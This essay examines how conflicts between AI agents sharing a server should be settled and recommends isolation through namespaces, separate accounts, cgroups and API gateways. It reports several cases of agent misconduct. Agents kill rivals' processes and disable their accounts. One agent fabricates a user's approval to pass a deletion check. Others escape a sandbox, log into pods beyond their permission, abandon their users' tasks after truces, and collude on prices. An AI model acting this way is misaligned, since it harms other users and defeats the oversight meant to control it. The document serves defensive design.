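# Should shared infrastructure or the agents themselves settle conflicts between AI agents?

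## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and pursues a task with little supervision. People now often run several at once on one machine, in one codebase or on one paid account, and the agents get in each other's way. One agent fills the disk that another needs, or two edit the same file and the later save overwrites the earlier one. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports experiments in which some agents found and killed their competitors' programs.

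When AI agents conflict, something has to determine which agent goes first, which waits and which stops working. The agents could decide this among themselves, or they could all have to go through a shared arbiter, such as a scheduler or a lock service. Operating system designers faced much the same choice decades ago, when they had to make several programs share one processor, and most of the terms come from them.

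### Agents, processes, locks and signals

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agent's model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command, a program called the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step.

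Harvard CS 61's course notes *Kernel 2* define a process as "a program in execution". Many processes can run the same program at once, and one agent can start many processes. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control over the machine. Processes have less, and the kernel lets them affect one another only through permitted channels such as files. The scheduler is the part of the operating system that chooses which process runs next. "Scheduler" can also mean a larger program that assigns GPUs or whole machines to waiting jobs.

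A lock is an exclusive claim on a resource. A process that needs to write to a file takes the lock first, and any other process that requests the lock has to wait. The lock is advisory if a process can ignore it and write to the file anyway, and enforced if the system refuses access without it.

A signal is a brief notice that the kernel delivers to a process. The system call that sends one is named "kill", although some signals only pause or resume a process. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, a process can catch or ignore SIGTERM, the ordinary termination signal, so a well-written program can save its work before it exits. SIGKILL also ends a process, but the process cannot catch, block or ignore it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, that accidentally typed `pkill -9 bash`. The command sends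 SIGKILL, which is signal number 9, to bash processes, and the agent killed itself because its own loop was a bash script.

Stopping an agent's task does not necessarily stop its processes. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, describes command-line agent tools that can list and stop tasks, but not reliably. The task's identifier belongs to the shell that launched the command. The command itself is a separate process and may still be running after the tool reports a stop. Anyone who stops an agent to free its GPUs should check that they are free.

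### Why operating systems stopped relying on cooperation

An operating system is software and needs the processor to do anything, but it does not run while a process is using that processor. *Mechanism*, a chapter of the textbook known as OSTEP (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), describes two ways for the operating system to get the processor back.

The older one is cooperative multitasking. The system waits until the running process gives up the processor, either through an explicit "yield" or through a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something like open a file or send a message. Early Macintosh systems worked this way, and Reineke's *Limited Direct Execution* also lists Windows 3.x and the Atari ST. Most programs make system calls often, so this usually worked. But if a bug trapped one program in an infinite loop with no system calls, nothing else could run,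 and the only remedy was to reboot the machine.

In preemptive multitasking, the operating system, rather than each program, decides when to switch between programs. A hardware timer interrupts the processor every few milliseconds, whatever is running, and the processor switches to kernel code. The kernel's scheduler then either lets the same process continue or saves its state and resumes another. Only the kernel can set the timer or turn it off. The method works because processes cannot change the mechanism that controls them. This is not automatically true of agents, which people often run with administrator rights.

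The timer's preemption prevented starvation but did not make sharing fair. In an example from Harvard's CS 61, a process called Eve loops forever, while another, Alice, yields whenever it runs. Without a timer, Eve can shut Alice out permanently. Preemption lets Alice run repeatedly, but Alice immediately yields each time, so Eve still gets most of the processor time.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that agents differ from conventional programs mainly in being less predictable. An operating system schedules deterministic code, whereas an agent's reasoning may differ between identical runs. This probably overstates the difference, since operating systems could not predict the infinite loop either. A more important difference is that an agent that finds a resource occupied can look up which process holds it and, given the privileges, remove that process, whereas a stuck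 program in 1990 merely occupied the processor.

### Three agents on one server

Suppose a server has 8 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It also hosts one production service, a program that real customers depend on, and is allowed 60 requests a minute to an outside API. Agents A, B and C work on this server for three different users. At their peaks, they need 6, 4 and 2 GPUs, or 12 in total.

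That looks like a conflict among all three, but it is narrower. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, a set of tests for agents that meet an occupied resource, define a capacity conflict between two tasks by the condition

C_A + C_B > C_R

where C_A is the capacity that the first task occupies, C_B is what the second requires and C_R is the total. (They also count cases where the sum fits but the second task becomes too slow to meet its requirement.) A and C together need exactly 8 GPUs, so they fit. B and C need 6. Only A and B, at 10, cannot run at their peaks together. C never has to wait, provided that whoever assigns the GPUs notices this.

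Under this definition, two tasks that share a resource conflict only if the second fails or falls short while the first holds the resource, and recovers once the first releases it. Some resources, such as a network port or a configuration setting, have no meaningful quantity. For these, a conflict is two claims that cannot both be satisfied.

The API allowance can run out much faster than the GPUs. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single program of that kind would use up the server's one-minute allowance in two seconds. The agents could cause this without attacking one another, just by each making requests as often as it could.

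### Contention and conflicting instructions

The problem with GPUs and API requests is contention, which occurs when two or more agents need a resource that cannot serve them all at once. Their tasks are compatible, so a queue solves the problem. If A and C run first and B runs after A has finished, all three users get what they asked for, though B's user gets it later than hoped.

Now suppose that A's user wants the production service rewritten in Rust, and B's user wants the same service rewritten in Go. If the agents take turns through a queue, A installs the Rust version and B replaces it with the Go version. A then finds that its version is gone and joins the queue again. The queue keeps them from changing the service at the same time, but each can succeed only by undoing the other's work. A and B have conflicting instructions, meaning tasks that cannot all succeed however the resources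 are shared.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the problem would go away if there were more of everything. Having 12 GPUs would end the contention, but no number of GPUs would settle a disagreement over which language a single service should use.

Anthropic tested a nearly identical case by giving three copies of the same model the job of migrating one Python backend, each to a different language. None of them knew at first about the others, and they fought over the backend. In the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that their instructions clashed, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. This was sensible because someone had to choose the language, and none of the three had the authority to do so.

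*Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, similarly distinguishes resource contention from "logical inconsistencies" such as contradictory outputs. It describes an escalation from priorities to neutral mediation and, in extreme cases, to an authoritative ruling. For A and B, the ruling is the step that matters, and it has to come from somebody who can overrule at least one of the two users.

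### Four arrangements

There are roughly four ways to handle such conflicts, and they differ mostly in how much they require of the agents.

The first is *unilateral settlement*, in which one agent ends the conflict by its own action. B finds no free GPUs, sees that A's process holds six of them, and kills that process. In an example from Xie and colleagues, an agent that has to install a package on a full disk clears the Downloads folder, deleting a large dataset that another agent has just downloaded. Unilateral settlement needs no infrastructure, but it requires a lot of judgement, because the agent would have to know whose work it is about to destroy, what that work is worth and whether anyone has authorised the step. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent can have the power to terminate a process without knowing any of this. Their ideal agent first tries to finish its task without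 disturbing the other agent's work. If the two tasks cannot coexist, it explains the conflict and leaves the decision to the user.

*Negotiation* requires agents that know of each other, describe their needs honestly and keep their bargains. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that pairs of agents coordinated badly across more than 650 programming tasks, even though they could message each other. Agents that do reach agreement may still fail their users. In several of Anthropic's runs, agents on the model Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages and let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded gracefully, abandoning their own users' instructions without anyone consulting those users.

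Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to negotiation on more general grounds. They argue that as the number of agents grows, some conflict becomes nearly certain however good the model is, that negotiation uses computation, and that nobody can debug or audit coordination that sits in a model's weights. The last point seems too strong to me, because many truces in Anthropic's runs took the form of commit messages and files that a person can read. But a record of one truce doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach another.

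The third arrangement is *infrastructure that informs but does not enforce*, such as a status page, a shared list of claims or an advisory lock. It works only if the agents check it and comply. The standard file lock on Linux is one example. A process with the right permissions "is free to ignore" it, according to the Linux manual's *flock(2)* page. Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler with little more than this. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two went for the same task, the version-control system Git made the second pick another. No agent directed the rest. This went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The claims covered only the names of tasks, so every agent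 could still change the same code. Carlini got the agents moving again by changing the test setup so that each could work on different bugs in different files.

With *infrastructure that enforces*, B cannot use a GPU until the scheduler has assigned it one. In *AIOS*, a design from 2024, a kernel schedules the agents' calls to the language model and controls their access to tools and storage. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) applies the idea to mobile phone networks, where several agents adjust the same radio equipment towards contradictory objectives. The agents only propose actions, and a layer called AURA resolves conflicts by order of priority before any action reaches the network. AURA can do this without knowing how each agent works internally.

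Enforcement requires the least of the agents, which only have to handle a refusal and wait. Yang and colleagues say that agents that manage locks themselves need to be far more sophisticated than agents under a system that manages locks for them, and that instructions in a prompt give only "limited and brittle guarantees". With enforcement, the burden falls on whoever builds the enforcement layer, who has to know in advance which resources need protection.

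Real systems mix the four. Carlini's setup enforced one rule, that no two agents could claim the same task, and left nearly everything else to the agents.

### Mechanism and policy

A layer can enforce a decision only after it has been made. *Policy and Mechanism in an Operating System* (Dewan, 2004) defines policies as ways to choose which activities to perform, and mechanisms as the implementations that enforce the choice. "First come, first served" is a policy, and the queue that carries it out is a mechanism. With a different sorting rule, the same queue could serve the most urgent or the smallest job first.

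The policy is more open to choice than the mechanism. According to OSTEP's *Introduction to Operating Systems*, an operating system may manage resources "efficiently or fairly or indeed with many other possible goals in mind". Yang and colleagues likewise find that the databases and version control agents use today supply transactions, branches and merges, but somebody still has to define when to isolate agents and which conflicts are acceptable.

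A trustworthy mechanism can therefore enforce a bad policy. Suppose the server's scheduler never assigns a GPU twice, no agent can get around it, and it always starts the smallest waiting job first. B submits one 4-GPU job after another. While each runs, at most 4 GPUs are free, and A needs 6. Whenever a job ends, B's next one goes ahead of A's because it is smaller. A's job never runs, yet a test of the scheduler's code would find no fault, because the scheduler is applying its rule correctly.

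Enforcement also makes a bad policy harder to work around. Suppose the rule is first come, first served with no time limit, and A keeps its 6 GPUs all weekend after its work is done. Under an advisory lock, B might notice that the GPUs are idle and use them, breaking the rule without harming anyone. Under an enforced lock, B has to wait until Monday or until someone with the authority to do so changes the rule.

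## What agents have done when nothing arbitrated

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published several experiments and one incident from its internal use of agents. All involve its Claude models, and agents from other companies may behave differently.

### A fight over a shared directory

The system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 9, 2026 report on how it tested the model, describes a number of Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. Because of a small fault, the harness sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they had to share files, utilities and API rate limits. Many of the agents killed the ones they were sharing with and tried to keep their own processes alive. Some wrote background scripts to kill duplicate processes.

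Each agent could solve its own mathematics problem without stopping another from solving its own, so the conflict came from contention over shared resources rather than from conflicting instructions. With separate directories and files, the agents would have shared little except the rate limits.

Some of the agents never worked out that other agents were killing their processes. They blamed a guardrail, which they thought was reading their reasoning and reacting to certain keywords. The mistake is understandable, because the operating system can report which signal ended a process, but whoever sent the signal doesn't have to give a reason. An agent that blames a guardrail won't look for the other agents or offer them a deal, and whatever it does to satisfy the guardrail leaves the conflict unresolved.

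Anthropic calls such fights very rare and observed only this one, which it found by automatically monitoring most of its internal traffic. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and fights between agents were rarer still. That is reassuring for someone who runs one agent in one directory, but the percentage is weak evidence about agents that have to share, because most of the responses presumably came from agents with no rival nearby. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents got in each other's way or how many of those occasions ended in a kill. In the one incident it observed, many agents killed others, so killing may be common once the conditions for it exist.

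### Reports since then

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes no second case of agents killing each other's processes. Its monitoring results do include attempts to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions, and one case of guessing passwords. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, dated September 1, also describes no second fight between agents.

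The September card contains a related case. Fable 5.1 was running an experiment that needed more computing power, and it could free some by deleting a job. A check required the user's explicit approval for the deletion, and the model passed it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. (The user did send an approval message after the model mentioned the deletion, but not in those words.) Anthropic does not report whose job it was, so this may not have been a conflict with another agent. The case is still relevant to anyone who builds such checks, since this one failed because it relied on the agent to report what the user had said.

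The lack of a second fight is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. The June incident happened because a harness mistakenly put agents in the same place. If that hasn't happened again, monitoring would have found no fights even if the newer models would still fight in that situation.

Deliberate testing does not fill the gap. For the September card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed another for bad behaviour. When a scenario called for other agents, the probing model played them, which the company concedes "may not reproduce realistic multi-agent dynamics". In July, Mythos 5 had reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 card and recommended that the company admit its limited coverage of multi-agent settings. Anthropic replied that it planned to include them in future.

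The shortage goes beyond these two documents. In late August, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards contained almost no multi-agent tests. Anderson found only some basic capability tests for Opus 5 and a simulated business competition, Vending Bench Arena.

There is less evidence from outside Anthropic. In June 2026, someone reported that an agent on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had cancelled the GPU runs of two other agents. If true, this is similar to B killing A's process on the shared server. But the only source is a single social media post, so the report can illustrate the problem but can't show how often such things happen or what the agent's user had told it to do.

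### Three agents and one backend

On August 13, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of one model fought over a single Python backend, after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, was on a fourth. The target languages for the backend included Rust, Go and TypeScript. The company let the agents work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

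Unlike the agents that fought over a directory in June, these agents had plenty of room to work. But their instructions conflicted, and they had enough power on the fourth machine to shut each other out.

Agents on every model soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. This was a natural guess, because each agent's work kept disappearing and nobody had told it that two others were doing the same job. The agents began to sabotage their rivals and protect their own work. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and they disabled each other's accounts. Anthropic describes some of what they wrote as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Some also tried to hide what they were doing from the others, as agents had in the June incident.

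One agent on the model Mythos Preview considered at some length whether to take away the other two agents' administrator rights. It noted that this would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against the risk that an endless series of rival installations would leave the service unusable. The argument has some force, because an outage also harms people. But the agent was a party to the dispute and was considering whether to settle it in its own favour.

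Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes:

- *Force*: an agent locks the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights or disabling their accounts.
- *Passivity*: all the agents but one refuse to take any further part.
- *Truce*: all three agents agree on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
- *Not settled*: the four hours run out before any of this happens.

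Outcomes varied widely by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic attributes the older models' results to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

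The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout, and a truce followed. A run can therefore count as a truce even though it included a unilateral settlement. This matters to the owner of a production service, because customers may have spent an hour with a service that several agents were breaking in turn. The lockout may also affect the terms of the truce, because an agent that has just lost and regained its access has seen what its rival can do and may agree to things it would otherwise have refused.

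### The case for leaving it to the agents

Even so, the truces are impressive, because the agents had no arbiter or agreed procedure, and with the best model they nearly always found a way to stop. Besides cleaning up and asking for a human, many apologised. An agent on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself "behaved badly".

The agents also noticed that their instructions were incompatible, which a scheduler could not have done. A queue or a lock would only have let them take turns undoing each other's work. Recognizing the conflict required reading the three instructions and understanding that only one language could be chosen. The agents' ability to do this is probably the best argument for involving them.

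They have also become better at sharing code. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a forum and a shared repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, sets of edits that wait for someone to merge them into the main version. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them and abandoned many that clashed with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

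In one version of that experiment, the prompt named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference to the games, which were bad in every version. An arbiter named in a prompt still has to make good decisions, and the other agents still have to heed them.

It is unclear how far the truces would carry over to other settings, partly because every run used three copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their Git branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Acting alike might have made truces easier, since an agent can guess how a copy of itself will respond to an offer, but it can also make conflicts worse. Anthropic had agents that could talk to each other play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if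 both do it. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Nobody has published a version of the backend experiment with agents from three different companies, which would be closer to what a shared server might have to host.

Anthropic doubts that waiting for better models will be enough, arguing that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. The experiment only partly supports this. Outcomes improved enormously from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, so something in the newer models helps. But the newer models could also lock out their rivals faster and more effectively, and the company reports that the Mythos models often did so before they made peace, by which time they could have done a lot of damage.

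### What the users lost

A truce among agents is not necessarily good for the people they work for. In the clearest case, the losing Mythos 5 agents dropped their users' tasks after the tournament. The Rust agent described its own proposal for the contest as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and in one reasoning trace it reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or looking for the measure that suited it.

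Two of the three users had to lose, but the agents chose the losers by benchmarking speed, which may not have been what the users cared about. Someone might want Go because the whole team knows it, and a benchmark wouldn't measure that. The agents that asked for a human instead left the choice open. Both outcomes count as truces under Anthropic's definition.

Agents can also make agreements that benefit them at the expense of people outside the conversation. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still colluded without any channel by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list. On a shared server, two agents might similarly agree to split the GPUs and leave none for a third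 agent.

Anderson argues that training agents to be either more or less stubborn has risks. An agent that is very attached to its task may fight for it, as in the backend experiment. An agent that defers easily may drop its task because other agents want it to, or join them in something worse. Anderson gives the example of OpenAI agents that attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared a message board, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them so deferential. Anderson adds that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the others influenced them.

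According to Anderson, Claude began to lie to rivals, threaten them and form cartels in Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist exploitation by hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. So developers can change how agents treat one another, but they cannot yet choose the result precisely. Operators of shared servers have even less control, since they usually have to accept agents as others have trained them.

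### A flood without a fight

The job-queue experiment went wrong without any attack. In the run with 2.4 million requests, Anthropic's system accepted only about one in 20,500.

A simplified example shows why the agents would ask so often. Suppose ten agents want places in a system that gives each free place to whichever request arrives next. If all ten ask equally often, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that doubles its rate sends 2 of every 11 requests and gets about 18% of the places. When the other nine respond by doubling their rates, each agent is back to a tenth, but the system has twice as many requests to handle. Nothing in this arrangement prevents the agents from speeding up again, and any agent that slowed down alone would lose places.

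A more considerate agent that asked once a second would lose nearly all the places to agents that asked 30 times a second. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on good practice might help, but adds that this depends on how people have prompted the agents, the agents' goals and the model's tendency to collaborate. An agreement would also leave the incentive to send extra requests, because any agent that broke it would still get more than its share. A queue that serves requests in order of arrival removes that incentive if it counts only each agent's first request.

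### What the agents lacked

The agents may have lacked knowledge of each other, a legitimate way to claim what they needed, or restraint. The cases differ in which of these would have helped.

Some of the agents in the June incident did not know that they had rivals. In the backend experiment, agents stopped fighting when they understood that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. But knowing about rivals was not enough to prevent the use of force, since the agents that disabled their rivals' accounts must have known about them.

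The source of an agent's information also matters. Anthropic tested how well an agent made decisions, such as which of two routes to take, when it had to rely on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. An agent that asks its rival how badly the rival needs the GPUs has the same problem, since the rival has a reason to exaggerate. A status page that the operating system fills in can at least show which process holds which GPU without relying on either agent's word.

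A legitimate way to claim resources would have helped most in the job-queue experiment, where the agents could only keep asking. It would also have helped in June, when an agent that found its rate limit exhausted could not reserve a share or find out who had used up the limit. The backend agents instead needed a decision from someone with authority over all three instructions.

Restraint is harder to judge. Every model in the backend experiment faced the same conditions, yet some mostly fought, while Mythos 5 had a 98% truce rate. So the model makes a large difference. But Mythos 5 agents also killed each other in June. They may have run on an earlier version of the model, since Anthropic used several before release. There may also have been more of them, making agreement harder. And an agent that believes a guardrail is killing its processes does not know there is another agent to make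 peace with. It would be unwise to treat restraint as a fixed property of a model, or to rely on a truce rate from one setting in another.

Some lapses occurred even when the agents knew the rule. Anthropic describes a case in which a human had told two agents not to edit a running job. Both acknowledged the instruction in their own words. One then took a message from the other, its supervisor, as approval to edit the job. File permissions that stopped both agents from making the change would have helped where more information would not.

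The published results don't show which of the three conditions mattered most, because Anthropic compared models and did not report runs that changed one condition at a time. In separate runs, the company could tell the agents about each other at the start, give them a person to ask who answers promptly, or take away their power to lock each other out. If the first change stopped most of the fighting, a simple list of who is working on what might be enough for many servers. If only the last one did, builders would need to restrict what agents can do to each other, even when the agents are well informed.

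In a loosely comparable experiment, Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, all of them could use a forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. The agents built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and those on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Anthropic reports no sabotage among the agents. It's impossible to say how much of that was due to the separate machines or the arbiter, because the agents also had compatible tasks and little reason to obstruct one another, though the same was true of the agents that killed each other over a shared directory in June.

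## Separate the agents and limit whom they can stop

Many conflicts between agents need no arbiter, because the agents have no reason to share the resource they are competing for, which in the June incident was mostly a directory. A builder can prevent these conflicts by giving each agent its own files, accounts and share of the hardware. Some conflicts will remain, but the builder can at least make sure no agent can settle them by killing another agent's processes.

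### How Linux decides who may send a signal

Suppose agent B is trying to get the 6 GPUs that agent A is using, and finds that A's training program has process ID 4127. B runs `kill -9 4127` to have the kernel send SIGKILL to that process. The kernel makes several checks before it delivers the signal.

The kernel first looks up the process ID. Each ID belongs to a PID namespace, which is a group of processes with its own numbering. According to the Linux manual's *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can see and signal only the processes in its own namespace and in namespaces below it. If A and B run in two namespaces side by side, B has no number that refers to A's program. In B's namespace, 4127 is either unused or belongs to one of B's own processes.

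If the kernel finds the process, it compares users. According to the Linux manual's *kill(2)*, the sender's real or effective user ID must equal the target's real or saved set-user-ID. A process has several IDs because some programs temporarily run with another user's rights. For ordinary programs these IDs are all the same, so in practice a process can signal any process of the same user that it can see. The CAP_KILL privilege lets a sender signal the target even if their IDs don't match.

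The kernel also enforces any sandbox the sender runs in. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program give up some of its rights, for itself and for every program it starts afterwards. One option restricts signals to processes in the same sandbox or in one nested inside it. The program can't lift the restriction later or add exceptions to it. A harness can therefore confine an agent this way without root access. It has to confine every agent, because a sandbox limits the signals its own processes can send but doesn't protect them from signals from outside.

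None of these checks depends on which agent started a process or how important the process is. If someone starts A, B and C from one login, with no namespaces or sandboxes, the kernel treats all their processes as belonging to the same user. Each agent can then kill everything the other two have started, along with that person's own text editor. Giving each agent its own user account, rather than just its own directory, limits what it can kill.

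People usually get namespaces by running each agent in a container, a set of processes with its own view of the machine and usually its own file system. Two agents in the same container can still signal each other if they run as the same user. The separation also works in only one direction, since a process in the parent namespace can see the processes in the namespaces below it and, with the right permissions, kill them. That makes the parent a good place for a supervisor, the program that starts and stops the agents.

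The supervisor also gets a reliable way to stop an agent completely. When the first process in a namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others in it. These include the commands that can outlive a stopped task, provided they run in that namespace.

Each container also needs its own process list. Without one, `ps` may show an agent process numbers from the parent namespace, while `kill` looks up numbers in the agent's own namespace. An agent that copies a number from `ps` to `kill` could kill the wrong one of its own processes.

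### Why root access defeats the separation

Root is the administrator account on Linux. Processes with full root privileges "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, so separate user accounts do not protect one agent from another that has root.

Linux divides root's power into units called capabilities, including CAP_KILL. Removing only CAP_KILL would not help much. CAP_SETUID lets B take on A's user ID and then pass the ordinary comparison. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets B tamper with the memory of A's program, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets B load code into the kernel, which performs all the checks. According to the manual, the broad capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN can plausibly be called "the new root".

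Agents often have root for routine tasks such as installing packages. They can have it more safely in a user namespace, which has its own set of user IDs, so a process can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. Because CAP_KILL applies only if the sender holds it in the target's user namespace, an agent can be root in its own container and have no power over processes elsewhere. The agents in the backend experiment, by contrast, had administrator rights on the machine they shared.

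### The model that tried to kill everything it could reach

An agent can send a dangerous signal even without a rival. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The company paused access to the model after it got around several restrictions. It then added safeguards and replayed a small set of the earlier situations to see what the safeguards would catch.

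In one replay, the model had many stuck `find` processes, which search for files, and every shell command hung. It tried to run `kill -9 -1`, which kills every process that the sender has permission to signal, except process 1 and, on Linux, the sender itself. The command timed out and did not execute. The new safeguards missed the attempt, which OpenAI judged to be of low severity.

That seems a fair description of what happened, since the command killed nothing and OpenAI mentions no other agent on the pod (a group of containers that run together). But the harm such a command can do depends almost entirely on where the agent runs it. In its own container, the agent would mostly have destroyed its own work. On the example server, with one account for everything, the same command would have ended A's training run and the production service. The agent that accidentally killed itself with `pkill`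 had picked its targets by name, but OpenAI's model didn't identify the stuck processes in its command, so only its permissions limited the damage.

The safeguards also missed another action. After the model found a resource missing, it logged into its owner's other pods without good reason. It also tried to log into other employees' pods but failed. Access controls presumably separated one employee from another, as such limits often do, but did not separate the pods of a single employee. Someone who runs five agents under one identity has the same gap.

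An agent with a hung shell still needs a way to recover. The commentary *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* proposes that the agent ask a supervisor for a restart, and that the supervisor restart only the job that agent owns. The agent then needs no general power to send signals.

Separation can also fail if an agent looks for a way around it. Before the pause, the OpenAI model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox so that it could post a result on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. Containers on one machine share a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let an agent out. Virtual machines with separate kernels are therefore safer for agents whose users don't trust each other.

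### Limits on what each agent can use

Signal permissions don't stop an agent from filling the memory or taking all the processor time. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes how Linux limits both with control groups. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and its children start in the same group, so an agent can't get around a limit by starting more processes. The groups form a tree. An operator can let an agent divide its share among subgroups, but the agent can't raise the limit set above them unless it can write to the files that set that limit. Each group also has a "populated" field, which changes to 0 once no live process remains in the group or below it. Anyone who has stopped an agent can check this field instead of trusting the tool that reported the stop.

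Memory usually needs a hard limit. Oracle's *About Resource Distribution Models* explains that the kernel may stop a process that goes over its limit. The agent that used too much memory then loses its own work instead of making another agent lose work. The limits can add up to more memory than the machine has, on the assumption that the agents won't all reach them at once.

The kernel can divide processor time by weight, giving each active group its share of the active groups' total weight. If A, B and C each have a weight of 100, each gets a third of the time when all three are busy. When C stops, A and B get half each. The kernel can reassign processor time within milliseconds, so the time is easy to share without leaving any of it idle.

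API requests need a separate limit, since control groups don't count them. Giving each agent its own API key helps only if the provider counts requests by key. *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, warns that capacity on Amazon's model service Bedrock belongs to the whole account. One agent that exceeds the quota can slow down all the others, whichever key it uses. In that case, the operator needs either separate accounts or a gateway, a program that holds the only real key, counts each agent's requests and refuses any above that agent's share.

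### Dividing the example server

With a gateway, the operator can split the 60 requests a minute into 20 for each agent. If B sends 30 requests a second, it uses up its 20 in less than a second, and A and C still have theirs. This split leaves some capacity unused. If C suddenly needs 45 requests, it has to spread them over three one-minute periods, even if A and B are sending nothing.

The server's 8 GPUs are harder to split. If A, B and C get fixed shares of 4, 2 and 2, A's job could never get the 6 GPUs it needs at its peak, even at night when B and C have finished. If A works 8 hours a day, its 4 GPUs also sit idle for the other 16. That is 64 of the server's 192 GPU-hours a day, or a third of its capacity.

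A better plan is to reserve 2 GPUs for C and leave the other 6 for A and B to use in turn. C then no longer competes with A and B, but its 2 GPUs sit idle whenever it has no work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a delay would harm C's user. AWS accepts this sort of waste for agents that serve customers directly, and recommends running them on infrastructure that background agents can't use.

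### Separate working copies

Code is much easier to separate than GPUs. The usual method is a Git worktree, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes as a linked working directory with its own branch. Each agent edits its own copy of the files and doesn't see the others' unfinished changes. The worktrees share one store of past versions, so creating another takes almost no time or disk space.

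A worktree prevents accidents more than attacks, because it is an ordinary directory and any agent with the right file permissions can write to it. Agents that might sabotage each other need their own complete copies of the repository under separate user accounts. Agents in separate worktrees also still share ports, databases and outside services unless someone separates those too, for example by giving each agent a scratch database.

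*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for separate copies. It introduces CAID, a system in which a manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which others and assigns the parts to "engineer" agents. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs tests and commits its changes. The manager then tries to merge the changes into the main branch. If they conflict with what is already there, the engineer who submitted them must fetch the latest version, resolve the conflict and resubmit.

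For comparison, Geng and Neubig put the engineers in one shared workspace, where the manager assigned them different files and told them not to interfere with each other. They ran both versions, and a single agent, on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Setup | PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Shared workspace with instructions | 55.5% | 56.1% |
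| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |

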